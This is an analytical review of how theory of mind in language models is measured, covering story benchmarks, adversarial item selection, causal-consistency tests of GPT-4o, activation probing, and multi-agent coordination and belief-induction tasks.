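The survey suggests that shortcuts inflate scores, but 16 studies is a small sample, and the tests differ in other ways. Those with machine validation may simply be harder. Some of the classification is also debatable. Soubki and Rambow list SimpleToM among five studies with better-than-human scores, but they based this on results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the awareness hint and on a guess at how well people would do. Without help, the same model averaged 63% over the three questions. Another of the five is by Strachan and colleagues, who wrote new faux pas stories in three versions to check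 whether a good score came from a fixed bias. That could count as machine validation.

### Searching for stories that models fail

A fixed test stays compromised once a shortcut or a leaked story is public. *Explore Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents ExploreToM, a program that generates new stories and questions and searches for difficult ones. It uses A*, a standard search method that keeps a list of unfinished solutions, estimates which is the most promising, and works on that one next. In ExploreToM, the solutions are stories, and the promising ones are those likely to make a language model answer incorrectly. For example, a story might begin with a woman putting a key in a drawer and become harder when she leaves, a colleague moves the key and somebody else watches through the door.

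A tester can run the program again for each new model, so models can't memorise the stories. Sclar and colleagues found that models were poor at state tracking, which means following how the situation changes during a story. A model that loses track of the key will make mistakes about what people believe, even if it understands that beliefs can be false.

The search makes the scores hard to compare. Soubki and Rambow report that GPT-4o scored 74% on a sample of 1,000 pairs of questions, but the program had used a different model, Mixtral, to generate those questions. GPT-4o would probably score lower on stories chosen because it fails them.

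Selecting items that current models fail is called adversarial selection, and it can make equally good models look very different. Suppose models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 stories correctly, their mistakes are unrelated, and the tester keeps only the 200 stories that A failed. A scores 0% on them, while B gets about 160 right, or 80%. If their mistakes overlap more and B fails half of the 200, B scores 50% and still seems far ahead. A would do a little better on a retest, because some of its failures were due to chance, but B would keep most of its false lead.

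Selecting the stories that a strong model fails also raises the share of faulty items. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 20 of the 1,000 stories. A model that makes 30 real mistakes will appear to fail 50 stories, including those 20. Faulty items make up 2% of all the stories but 40% of the selected ones. This share grows as the model improves, so someone needs to recheck the selected stories by hand.

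Adversarial selection is still a good way to find where a model fails. To rank models, the tester could select stories using models outside the comparison, or also give every model a random sample. The tester should also give the selected stories to people. If people fail the same stories as the models, the stories may be confusing rather than good tests of theory of mind.

ExploreToM can also produce training data. Models trained on its stories improved by up to 29 percentage points on well-known theory-of-mind benchmarks, which use different stories, so the models had learned something that transfers. However, many such benchmarks use the Sally-Anne plot. Getting better at tracking where objects are and who saw them move would raise a model's scores on those without necessarily helping it recognise a joke or a hint.

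### Forty-six kinds of task

In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) tried to cover a wider range of tasks. They adapted tasks from psychology and added four of their own, for a total of 46 kinds of task with 8,513 entries in Chinese and English. Besides false beliefs, the tasks cover emotions, desires, intentions, knowledge, perception and non-literal language. They asked each four-option question five times with the options in different orders, so a model would gain little by always choosing the first option.

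The 22 models tested ranged from Llama 2 to GPT-5.1. Across all the tasks, the early models averaged between 45% and 55%, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max averaged above 80%. Tasks from earlier benchmarks were close to saturated, with average scores between 90% and 100% on most questions, but the new tasks were much harder.

Even the models with the best overall scores did much better on some tasks than on others. Most models scored between 80% and 95% on emotions, desires and non-literal language. On perception tasks, such as working out what a scene looks like from another person's position, the median score was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. This is plausibly because the models often chose an answer that described the scene from the wrong viewpoint.

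GPT-5.1 scored 96% on a task about hidden emotions but only 62% on the See-Know Task, which tests whether a model can link what someone has seen to what they know. Children learn to make that link before they understand hidden emotions. Even earlier, they learn that someone else may like different food, which the yummy-yucky task tests, but the models averaged only about 60% on it. Tong and colleagues conclude that the models may imitate theory of mind using patterns in language, without the grounding in perception that children have.

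The scores alone can't establish that. Psychologists designed many of the perception tasks as visual tasks, and a written description of a room may require spatial reasoning that a child looking at the room doesn't need. Tong and colleagues also told the models to answer with just a letter. A person asked to imagine a scene from another position would probably want to think first, and reasoning helped with several of the altered stories in de Haan and colleagues' study. The perception tasks would be worth repeating with pictures and letting the models reason before they answer.

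Forty-nine people helped check the entries in this study, including 42 graduate students in philosophy and AI who had been trained on the tasks, so they are also not a human baseline in the usual sense. Their answers on the perception tasks agreed completely, which is good evidence that the questions have clear answers, but not that untrained people would get them all right.

GPT-5.1 also drafted most of the entries, which may have given it an advantage. When its intended answer differed from the annotators' answer, the researchers revised or discarded the item. This removed some of the questions that GPT-5.1 had misunderstood, which is roughly the reverse of adversarial selection and makes GPT-5.1's low See-Know score more convincing. For two kinds of task, including one on imagining another person's view, the model's drafts were so poor that people had to write or correct the material.

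### Writing out who believes what

Every test so far marks answers to questions. In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) instead ask a model to list what each character believes. In their example, Alice puts a ball in a box and Bob leaves. Alice then moves the ball to a basket. A model correctly answers "box" when asked where Bob will look, but its list gets Bob's belief about Alice wrong. Bob didn't see her move the ball, so he should still think she believes it is in the box.

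OmniToM uses 895 stories from an earlier benchmark, ToMBench, and 22,343 statements, each recording a fact of the story or something a character believes. Another language model, GPT-5, compares the tested model's list with a reference list. The score, called F1, combines the share of the model's statements that match the reference (precision) with the share of reference statements that it found (recall):

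F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference contains ten beliefs and a model writes eight, six of which match. Its precision is 75%, its recall is 60%, and its F1 is about 67%. A model can't get a high score by listing every belief it can think of, because its precision would fall.

| Model | Right answers to questions | F1 for written beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.7% | 61.6% |
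| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.3% | 55.8% |
| Mistral Large | 73.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54.0% | 58.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19 points lower on the lists than on the questions, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. One counts right answers to multiple-choice questions, some of which a model can get right by guessing, and the other measures the overlap between two lists. The rankings are easier to compare. Gemma 3 came last of nine models on the questions but second on the lists, so the two methods evidently test somewhat different abilities.

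The reference lists are imperfect too. People wrote lists for 21 stories by hand, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rest. Bawatneh and colleagues chose Claude because it came closest to the human lists, but its F1 against them was only about 73%, even with detailed instructions and worked examples. A score near 100% may therefore be unattainable for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. When a version of Llama replaced GPT-5 as the judge, the other models' scores rose by 14 to 19 points. GPT-5 had agreed with human judges more often than Llama had, so its scores are more credible, but the exact values are not very reliable. Using reference lists from Mistral changed the scores less but still put Gemma ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

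In another part of the test, models receive the reference statements and label each one in seven ways, for example by whether it is true and how the character came to believe it. The best overall accuracy was 86%. Some of that accuracy is easy to get, because about 92% of the statements are labeled "neutral" for context, and a program that always chose "neutral" would score about 92% on that label.

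Models were much worse at labelling whether one character, several or everyone has access to a piece of information. GPT-5 got only 67% of these labels right, although it scored 98.5% on SimpleToM's awareness question. The labels have three options and may be open to dispute, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. But the correct answer to SimpleToM's awareness question is always "no", while OmniToM requires a model to distinguish what characters know from what they don't. This is another reason to suspect that the awareness question makes models look better than they are at judging what other people know.

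Bawatneh and colleagues also found stories for which a model answered every question correctly but wrote that an absent character knew about an event. They give examples but don't estimate how common this is. The model may have reached its answers by a shortcut, or it may have followed the story correctly and made a mistake while writing a long list of beliefs. The list alone doesn't show which happened, because a model may not use the beliefs it writes down when it answers a question.

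## Testing for a consistent causal model of other minds

Whether a language model that passes false-belief stories "has" theory of mind depends partly on what the phrase means. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that much of the disagreement comes from mixing two meanings. In the first, a system has theory of mind if it gives the same answers as people about what others think and will do. In the second, it must also reach those answers by the same kind of computation. Ullman's machine with memorised multiplication answers, for example, could multiply only in the first sense.

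The same result can count differently under the two meanings.

| Result | If matching answers is enough | If the computation must match |
|---|---|---|
| A model solves most standard false-belief stories | Good evidence for theory of mind | Weak evidence, since a shortcut could give the same answers |
| It fails when the bag is transparent | A few errors among many right answers | Evidence against, unless it misread the scene |
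| People fail the same altered story | The model resembles people | Undecided, since the same error can have different causes |

Hu and colleagues find that most claims in favour of theory of mind in language models rely on the first meaning and most claims against it rely on the second, so both can be true. They prefer the second because a developer can correct a model's published failures one at a time, which raises its score without changing its method. They recommend testing models that anyone can download, because those don't change between tests.

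But nobody is sure which computation people use. The classic view is that people have a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, and run it in reverse to infer beliefs and desires from what they see. Other researchers think people imagine themselves in another person's place, or read mental states fairly directly from visible cues. Some definitions add conditions. For example, *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) requires continual updating from experience, which a model with fixed weights could meet only within a conversation, if at all.

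### Three requirements and two small worlds

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) treats theory of mind as a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. It tests whether GPT-4o has any such model, so it doesn't have to decide how people reason about minds. The model should be coherent (it combines beliefs, desires and costs systematically), abstract (it works the same way in different settings) and consistent (the same model predicts actions and explains them).

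A system could meet the last two requirements with a theory very unlike a human's. For example, it might predict that people walk toward food they dislike, and infer from a walk toward the apples that someone dislikes apples. It would be consistent, but it would fail any test marked against human answers.

The first task, ContainerWorld, tests coherence. A man stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. He can't see inside, but he has a belief about what is in each one, and he likes one or both of the fruits. Nine combinations of contents, nine of beliefs and three possible desires make 243 stories. GPT-4o predicts which container he will open, and the researchers record the probability it gives to each answer.

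The human baseline for this test is a rule called HumanToM, based on earlier research into how people predict actions. No people took the test itself. Under this rule, the man crosses the room only if he thinks the basket holds something he likes and the box doesn't. The researchers also made simpler rules that leave out beliefs, desires or the effort of crossing the room.

The second task, MovieWorld, has the same structure. A man at a foreign film festival can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or both, and he has beliefs about what kind each one is. Waiting is the drawback, as walking was in the first task. Muchovej and colleagues give these rates of agreement between GPT-4o and the rules in an earlier version of the paper.

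| Rule | ContainerWorld | MovieWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, desires and cost (HumanToM) | 87.2% | 60.1% |
| Cost only (always the nearer or earlier option) | 74.1% | 45.3% |
| Desires and cost | 65.8% | 49.0% |
| Beliefs and desires | 28.0% | 25.1% |

GPT-4o agreed best with the full rule in both worlds, and the researchers accept that it may have a coherent theory of mind. The 87% agreement is less impressive given that HumanToM picks the box in 85% of the stories, so a program that always said "box" would agree with it almost as often. But the percentages imply that GPT-4o chose the basket in 34 of the 36 stories where HumanToM does, and in only 29 of the other 207.

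By the same arithmetic, GPT-4o chose the later film in all 36 MovieWorld stories where HumanToM does, but also in 97 where HumanToM chooses the earlier one, so all its disagreements were in one direction. Muchovej and colleagues think the change from distance to time probably explains the lower agreement. If so, GPT-4o may have handled beliefs and desires well but given little weight to a 90-minute wait, as a festival visitor might too.

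The wording could also have contributed. *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an early workshop version of the study, includes the prompts. The question in ContainerWorld is which container the man "would" take fruit from, while the question in MovieWorld is which screening he "should" go to. The MovieWorld question sounds like a request for advice, and good advice depends on which films are really showing.

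In their main test of abstractness, Muchovej and colleagues compare GPT-4o's answers to stories in one world with its answers to the matching stories in the other. This test doesn't use HumanToM.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds |
|---|---|
| The action | 0.48 |
| The belief | 0.78 |
| The desire | 0.18 |
| Belief and desire together | 0.39 |

They expected correlations near 1 and concluded that GPT-4o has no abstract theory of mind, except possibly for beliefs. But any system that treats waiting differently from walking would have low correlations for actions and desires, however well it understands people. Testing a third world with another kind of physical effort would distinguish between the two explanations.

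### Running the prediction backwards

To test consistency, the researchers also asked GPT-4o to infer the man's beliefs, his desires or both from the container he chose. In a simplified example, the man thinks that one container holds only apples and the other only oranges, and he likes apples, oranges or both. The table gives invented probabilities that he walks to the distant basket.

| What he likes | If he thinks the apples are in the basket | If he thinks the oranges are in the basket |
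|---|---|---|
| Only apples | 90% | 5% |
| Only oranges | 5% | 90% |
| Both | 10% | 10% |

If he likes only apples and thinks they are in the basket, we should predict that he will go to the basket. Suppose instead that we see him go there but know nothing about his mind. If all six combinations were equally likely beforehand, we get the probability of each by dividing its number by the total, 210%. There is a 43% probability that he likes only apples and thinks they are there, and a 43% probability that he likes only oranges and thinks they are there. Each of the two combinations in which he likes both has a probability of about 5%, and the remaining two have about 2% each. We can infer that he probably expects to find a fruit he likes in the basket, but we can't tell which one.

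If we also learn that he likes only apples, just the first row is left. The probability that he thinks the apples are in the basket is then 90 / (90 + 5), or about 95%. A system would be inconsistent if it predicted his walk correctly but now answered that he thinks the apples are in the box.

Muchovej and colleagues did this calculation with GPT-4o's own predictions and compared the results with the inferences GPT-4o gave when asked directly. In ContainerWorld, the two did not correlate positively. In MovieWorld, the correlation was 0.57 for desires, 0.13 for beliefs and desires together, and 0.03 for beliefs.

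They also used a more lenient test, which doesn't require GPT-4o to reason with probabilities. They fed each belief or desire that GPT-4o inferred back into its predictions and checked whether the predicted action matched the one it had been asked to explain. The last two columns of this table follow from the study's design, if the test used every combination, but are not from the study itself.

| What GPT-4o inferred | ContainerWorld | MovieWorld | Random guessing | Best possible under HumanToM |
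|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 77.6% | 81.1% | 50% | 83% |
| Desire | 57.6% | 83.5% | 50% | 72% |
| Both | 55.6% | 88.9% | 50% | 100% |

Guessing earns 50% because every set of facts appears once with each of the two actions, and any guess fits exactly one of them. The best possible score can be below 100% because some actions have no explanation under the rule. For example, if a man likes both fruits, no belief about the containers would lead HumanToM to predict that he crosses the room. GPT-4o's predictions differ from HumanToM's, so its best possible scores differ too, which is how it could score 83.5% on desires in MovieWorld.

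Muchovej and colleagues expected scores near 100% and conclude that GPT-4o's predictions are unrelated to its inferences. "Unrelated" is too strong, because the scores for inferring desires, and for inferring beliefs and desires together, are close to chance in ContainerWorld but well above it in MovieWorld. The scores for inferring beliefs and desires together are also imprecise, because each world had only 18 such questions.

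When a language model's inferences are weak, another program can do the work of reasoning back from an action to a mental state. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) uses a language model to suggest possible mental states and estimate how likely each is to lead to the action. An ordinary program then does the calculation in the example. On the paper's task, this method came close to the best possible answers and beat language models working alone.

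### Newer models

Muchovej and colleagues tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o in November 2024, and much stronger models have come out since. In their 2025 conference abstract, they draw a conclusion only about GPT-4o, but in the 2026 abstract they extend it to language models in general. They expect other models to do similarly because language models have had trouble recovering causal models from statistical patterns, but they acknowledge that they tested only one.

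No one seems to have published results from the same test on a model from 2026. One obstacle is that the method needs the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers. Some companies don't provide these, which is why the researchers couldn't test Claude 3.5. A tester could instead ask each question many times and count the answers, but this would cost more.

The closest newer tests cover parts of the problem. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether four models can infer a goal from the first few steps of a plan. GPT-5.4 was better than GPT-4o at reasoning from incomplete plans and at identifying what must be true before an action is possible. But its stated confidence did not match the evidence well, and all four models gave less weight to goals in the middle of the list. The study doesn't test whether a model would predict the same steps if told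 the goal.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) links questions about beliefs to tasks in which a model must act so that others come to believe something. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks, more than the human participants. For some models, a wrong answer to the question predicted failure on the linked task, but not for GPT-5. An AI that uses a single model of other minds for both should make related errors, so GPT-5's result could be a sign of inconsistency. It could also mean that its few errors had more to do with the format of the questions and tasks than with reasoning about beliefs.

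### Reading a belief inside a model

Researchers can only guess from a model's answers how it computed them. If anyone can download the model, they can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. A linear probe is a simple program that multiplies some of these numbers by weights, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, such as the probability that a character believes the keys are in the drawer. Researchers train the weights on some stories and test them on others.

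*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained probes on two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. The probes could separately read what the main character believed and what an all-knowing reader would believe. According to the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), pushing the activations in the directions the probes had found changed the models' performance on theory-of-mind tasks, including tasks not used to train the probes. The review also describes later work on more models, which found that the signal for the character's belief was better in larger models but shifted with irrelevant changes to the prompt. The signal for the facts was more stable. This fits the pattern in the altered stories, where models often answered from the facts or from habit.

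A successful probe shows that researchers can extract the belief from the activations, but not that the model uses it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) explains that researchers need separate evidence of use, and also have to check that the probe hasn't simply learned the task on its own. One check is to train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If it does equally well, its success is weak evidence about the model. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers can remove it from the activations and see whether the answers change.

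Information can go unused because later stages of the computation don't draw on it, or because another signal outweighs it. If a probe reads the right belief in 95% of stories but the model answers only 60% correctly, then in at least 35% of stories the model answers wrongly even though the right belief is readable. Something similar may happen when a model correctly states what a character knows but predicts the wrong behaviour.

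Changing the activations provides better evidence, but a large enough change may alter the answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) cautions that probing alone can't identify the natural route from information to action. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models moving through simple grids. When they replaced a model's written reasoning with reasoning from another decision, its action followed the new text, but editing its activations had only a limited effect. This study concerned the models' own beliefs about a grid, so the result may not apply to beliefs about other people.

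Researchers can also read too much into an improvement. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2025) raised a small model's accuracy on belief questions from 32.5% to 46.7% by steering its activations. Their probe readings for emotional content also rose, and they conclude that emotional understanding is responsible for the improvement. But steering changes many things at once, so accuracy and the probe readings could both rise without one causing the other. The steered model also still got more than half the questions wrong.

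### The lookback mechanism

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how a model tracks beliefs. It uses simple stories in which two people each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model must say what Carla believes the cup contains, or answer "unknown" if she couldn't know.

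According to Prakash and colleagues, the model marks each person, container and drink as first or second in the story. It stores the marks for Carla and the cup together with the word "coffee". When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model uses their marks to find the matching drink's position, which is second. It then uses that position to fetch the word "coffee". They call each of these steps a lookback.

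They tested this by copying activations from a second story into the original. The second story reverses the order and uses new drinks, so the right answer is "tea", the first drink mentioned. A language model processes text in a series of layers. When the researchers copied activations at the end of the prompt from a late layer of Llama-3-70B, the answer to the original story changed from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, because the model had already retrieved the word by that layer. When they copied from a middle layer, the answer became "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied activations evidently represented "the first drink", which is beer in the original story. A model that only associated Carla with coffee would not be expected to answer "beer".

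In other stories, a sentence states whether one person can see what the other does. Copying the activations for "can see" into a story where the person couldn't see changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the right drink. Prakash and colleagues think the model uses a third lookback to add what the observed person knows to the observer's beliefs, but they are less sure exactly what information this lookback retrieves.

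These results are good evidence that the models follow a general procedure on these stories instead of recalling stock answers, which counts against the view that language models can only match surface patterns. But the procedure covers only a small part of theory of mind. The stories specify who can see whom, so the model doesn't have to infer it from a closed door or a transparent bag. They involve no desires, and the model never has to infer a belief from an action. All 80 cases were ones the model had answered correctly, so the results don't explain its failures.

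Much of the procedure may have nothing to do with minds. Tracking which drink belongs to Carla is like tracking which price belongs to which product. One way to check is to use stories about outdated records. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) includes such controls, for instance a printed bus schedule that still shows the old departure time. If a part of the model matters for stories about mistaken people but not for stories about outdated records, it is more likely to be specific to beliefs.

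These findings don't contradict the GPT-4o study, which used a different model and mostly tested how beliefs and desires lead to actions. They do weaken Tiehen's broader argument, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, that language models can't have theory of mind because it is a causal theory and they can't learn causal relations. If that is meant as a limit on what training can produce, it needs to be tested model by model. The lookback results show that training can produce a reusable procedure for tracking beliefs, though not that the model understands what causes them.

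### Whether people would pass

People are inconsistent too. They may predict that a friend will cross town for a cheaper shop, then explain the trip by something unrelated to price. Hu and colleagues point out that researchers often assume people would get everything right, although people also did worse on the altered false-belief stories. If people fell well short of perfect consistency in ContainerWorld and MovieWorld, GPT-4o's inconsistency there wouldn't show that it lacks theory of mind.

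There is some evidence on the other side. Gelpí and colleagues note that models that reverse predictions in the way shown above can accurately predict people's inferences on a variety of tasks. But such models could predict the average inferences of many people even if each person were inconsistent, because individual errors tend to cancel out.

To settle this, the same people would have to answer every kind of question in both worlds. This is feasible because the questions can leave out the real contents of the containers, which don't affect what the man does, since he can't see them. Each world then has only 27 predictions and 26 inferences, so each person would answer 106 questions. The researchers should calculate consistency for each person separately and mix the questions so that people can't easily copy their earlier answers.

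Some people should also answer the questions twice, because inconsistency in a person's answers within one world limits how closely they can match that person's answers in another. If repeated answers in each world correlate at 0.7, even a perfectly general theory of mind would produce a correlation of only about 0.7 between worlds. GPT-4o's 0.48 for actions would then look much closer to human performance than to a perfect 1. If people's answers instead correlated at 0.9 between worlds, the gap would be real, and if they correlated at only about 0.5, the test would be too strict to show that anyone lacks theory of mind.

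## Tests in which the system must deal with another mind

In the stories about Sally, Sam and Mary, the test-taker has to say what someone thinks or will do, but never has to act on the answer. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models "broken" because the benchmarks leave out this step. They distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting what another agent will think or do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's behaviour well to a particular agent.

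Psychologists rarely need to test separately whether people understand someone else and whether they act on that understanding. Someone who knows that a friend hates olives won't order an olive pizza to share, so asking about the friend's tastes is usually enough. Riemer and colleagues argue that testers can't assume the same of a language model, because its answer to a question may have no connection with what it does next. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this the knowing-doing gap.

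### Predicting a move and answering it

Their simplest case is a game of rock, paper, scissors that lasts 100 rounds. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The partner always plays the same move. If that move is rock, a sensible player notices the pattern after a few rounds and plays paper for the rest of the game.

Riemer and colleagues measure failure by regret, the reward a player missed by not playing as well as possible against this partner:

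regret = sum over all rounds of (best possible reward − actual reward)

Suppose a model plays paper 40 times, rock 30 times and scissors 30 times against the partner who always plays rock. It wins 40 rounds, ties 30 and loses 30, for a total of 10 points. Playing paper every time would have earned 100, so its regret is 90, or 0.9 per round. Random play has an expected regret of 1 per round.

The researchers also asked each model, in separate prompts, to predict the partner's move. They then calculated the regret the model would have had if it had always played the best reply to its prediction.

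| Player | Predictions that were right | Actual regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple counting program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

The last column is calculated from the first. If the partner plays rock and the model wrongly predicts scissors, it would reply with rock, which ties and scores 1 point less than a win. If it wrongly predicts paper, it would reply with scissors, which loses and scores 2 points less. A wrong prediction therefore loses 1.5 points on average. LLaMA-2 70B predicted wrongly 3.2% of the time, which would give a regret of 0.048. Its actual regret was twenty times as high, almost as bad as if it had chosen its moves at random.

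Choosing the three moves equally often is a reasonable strategy in general, because it is the game's Nash equilibrium and no opponent can exploit it. But it gives no advantage against an opponent who is this easy to beat.

### Bad planning or bad understanding

A model that predicts its partner will play rock but doesn't play paper may understand the partner well enough and be bad at choosing a reply. Some of Riemer and colleagues' results support this objection. When they told Llama-3-70B which move the partner was about to make, its regret was still 0.238 per round, and 0.153 when the prompt also stressed getting the highest reward. The counting program had a lower regret, 0.083, even though it had to learn both the partner's habits and the rewards from scratch. The researchers suspect that the models have trouble reasoning over the long record of past rounds, which is not a problem specific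 to modeling other minds.

They answer that the outcome matters more than its cause. Someone deciding whether to let an AI system act on its own needs to know how well it acts, and a good score on prediction can mislead them. This is a good reason to run such tests, but a weaker reason to call the result a measure of theory of mind. The counting program beats nearly every language model at this game, yet few people would credit it with understanding anyone, and the partner has no beliefs or desires to understand. A useful control would replace the partner with three levers, one of which always gives a reward. If a model can't settle on that lever, its problem has nothing to do with understanding other minds.

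Riemer and colleagues offer a way to check whether a game requires adapting to the partner. They take the best strategy against one partner and measure its regret, the reward it misses, against each partner. In rock, paper, scissors with partners who always repeat one move, playing paper earns the full reward against rock, misses 1 point a round against paper and misses 2 against scissors, so the average regret is 1. A game in which one strategy is best against everyone would score 0 and couldn't test functional theory of mind. By this measure, the prisoner's dilemma, another of their games, is a poor test when the partner always repeats one move. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray, and betrayal earns more whatever the partner does.

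The distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reversed the pattern. It played better than the counting program but predicted the partner's move only 64% of the time. Its results were erratic against partners who respond to the player's moves, with regret rising to 0.906 in rock, paper, scissors but better play than the counting program in a coordination game. A model can therefore do well on the literal measure and poorly on the functional one, or the reverse. These are all open models from 2025 or earlier, and newer tests are harder.

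### Choosing the same word

A Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is an option that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it too. Two friends who lose each other in a station might both go to the big clock. In *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a language model have to find such a point, and the right choice depends on what each copy knows about the other.

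Each player receives a profession and the same four words in random order, and the players win if they choose the same word. In one game, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". Both players also learn from the prompts what each of them knows.

| Who knows the other's profession | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | Stitches | It suits both professions |
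| Only the tailor | Scalpel | The surgeon has no reason to choose "fabric", and the tailor knows this |
| Neither player | Bicycle | It doesn't depend on either profession |

Rocca and colleagues ran 14 models on 10 such pairs of professions, in all three conditions and with three kinds of prompt, for a total of 90 games per model. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the expected word in nearly every game when one or both players knew the other's profession. When neither did, it did poorly unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. Most of the other models, which were mainly small open ones, found the expected word in fewer than half the games even when both players knew each other's profession, and in about 20–30% when only one player knew. When neither player knew, most found it in 10–30% of games with the more helpful prompt and almost never without it. Two players choosing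 at random would both pick the expected word 6% of the time.

A pair's score understates how well each player does. If each player independently chooses the right word in 70% of games, the pair succeeds in only 49%. When only the tailor knew both professions, the tailor caused most of the failures by choosing "fabric" or "stitches" and forgetting that the surgeon lacked this knowledge. In their written reasoning, the models often assumed the other player had knowledge that the prompt had ruled out. In many other games, the reasoning correctly stated what both players knew, but the players still chose different words, as the planning objection would predict.

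The study has no human baseline, only the word that the researchers think a rational player should choose. That word is debatable when neither player knows the other's profession. A tailor who sees "scalpel" on the list might guess that the other player is a surgeon, expect the surgeon to make a similar guess, and choose "stitches". Rocca and colleagues plan to test pairs of people, which would show whether "bicycle" is the natural choice. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, so it may have had an advantage in seeing how the words fit together.

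### Working together in a simulated house

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts two or more agents in a simulated house and gives each of them private information. For example, the only agent that knows which cabinet the team needs may be barred from the room the cabinet is in. Agents can send only a few messages, and in more than half of the 300 tasks, some pairs can't message each other. The team succeeds if every object ends up in the right place or state. At the end, the researchers also ask the agents what their partners know, such as whether a partner thinks the fridge is open, so they can compare functional and literal theory of mind on the same task.

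No people took the test. Its baseline is a run in which every agent knows all the secrets. If the agents fail even then, the researchers discard the task, because the problem must lie in moving around the house or handling objects. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks would have been physically impossible.

The table gives the average over three attempts at each task. The hard set comes from a generator whose examples were mostly tasks that current models had failed.

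| Model | Standard tasks solved | Standard belief questions passed | Hard tasks solved | Hard belief questions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
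| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

Some runs of the last three models are missing and count as failures. The percentages are consistent with 40 tasks per set, although the paper mentions 150.

Juneja and colleagues emphasise a stricter score, the share of tasks a model solves on all three attempts. Every model scores 0% on the hard set by this measure. But a model with a 6.7% chance of success on each attempt has only about a 0.03% chance of succeeding three times in a row, so we would expect it to score 0% on 40 tasks. Average scores still show a wide gap between answering and acting on the hard set.

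Part of that gap arises because the researchers steered the generator toward tasks that models had failed to complete, rather than belief questions that models had answered wrongly. This favours the literal score. On the standard set, where the steering was slightly weaker, the two Gemini models solved more tasks than belief questions. Completing a task also takes many correct steps in a row, while a belief question takes only one answer.

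The failure analysis is more informative than the size of the gap. The researchers examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination of knowledge. In one, the only agent who knew which table to use wrote first to a partner it couldn't reach, then sent the reachable partner something irrelevant. In eight of the 40, an agent did its job, but the teammate who needed to know never found out. Some of these failures may still be planning errors. The baseline, which reveals every secret, removes both the need to understand partners and the need to ration messages, so it can't separate the two.

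### Making someone believe something

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* reverses the Sally-Anne task. The model is given a belief that a character should end up with, and must bring it about through actions rather than conversation. It can send characters in and out of rooms, move objects and change their state. To make Sally think her marble is in the basket when it isn't, the model could put the marble there while she watches, send her out and then move it. Some goals concern beliefs about beliefs, and a task can combine up to three goals.

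The researchers built 600 tasks in five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception. They also turned each task into a finished story with questions, and the model passed only if it answered every question correctly. The percentages below come from the study's counts for the 440 tasks that involve false beliefs.

| Model | Induced the belief | Answered the questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% |
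| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 7% |

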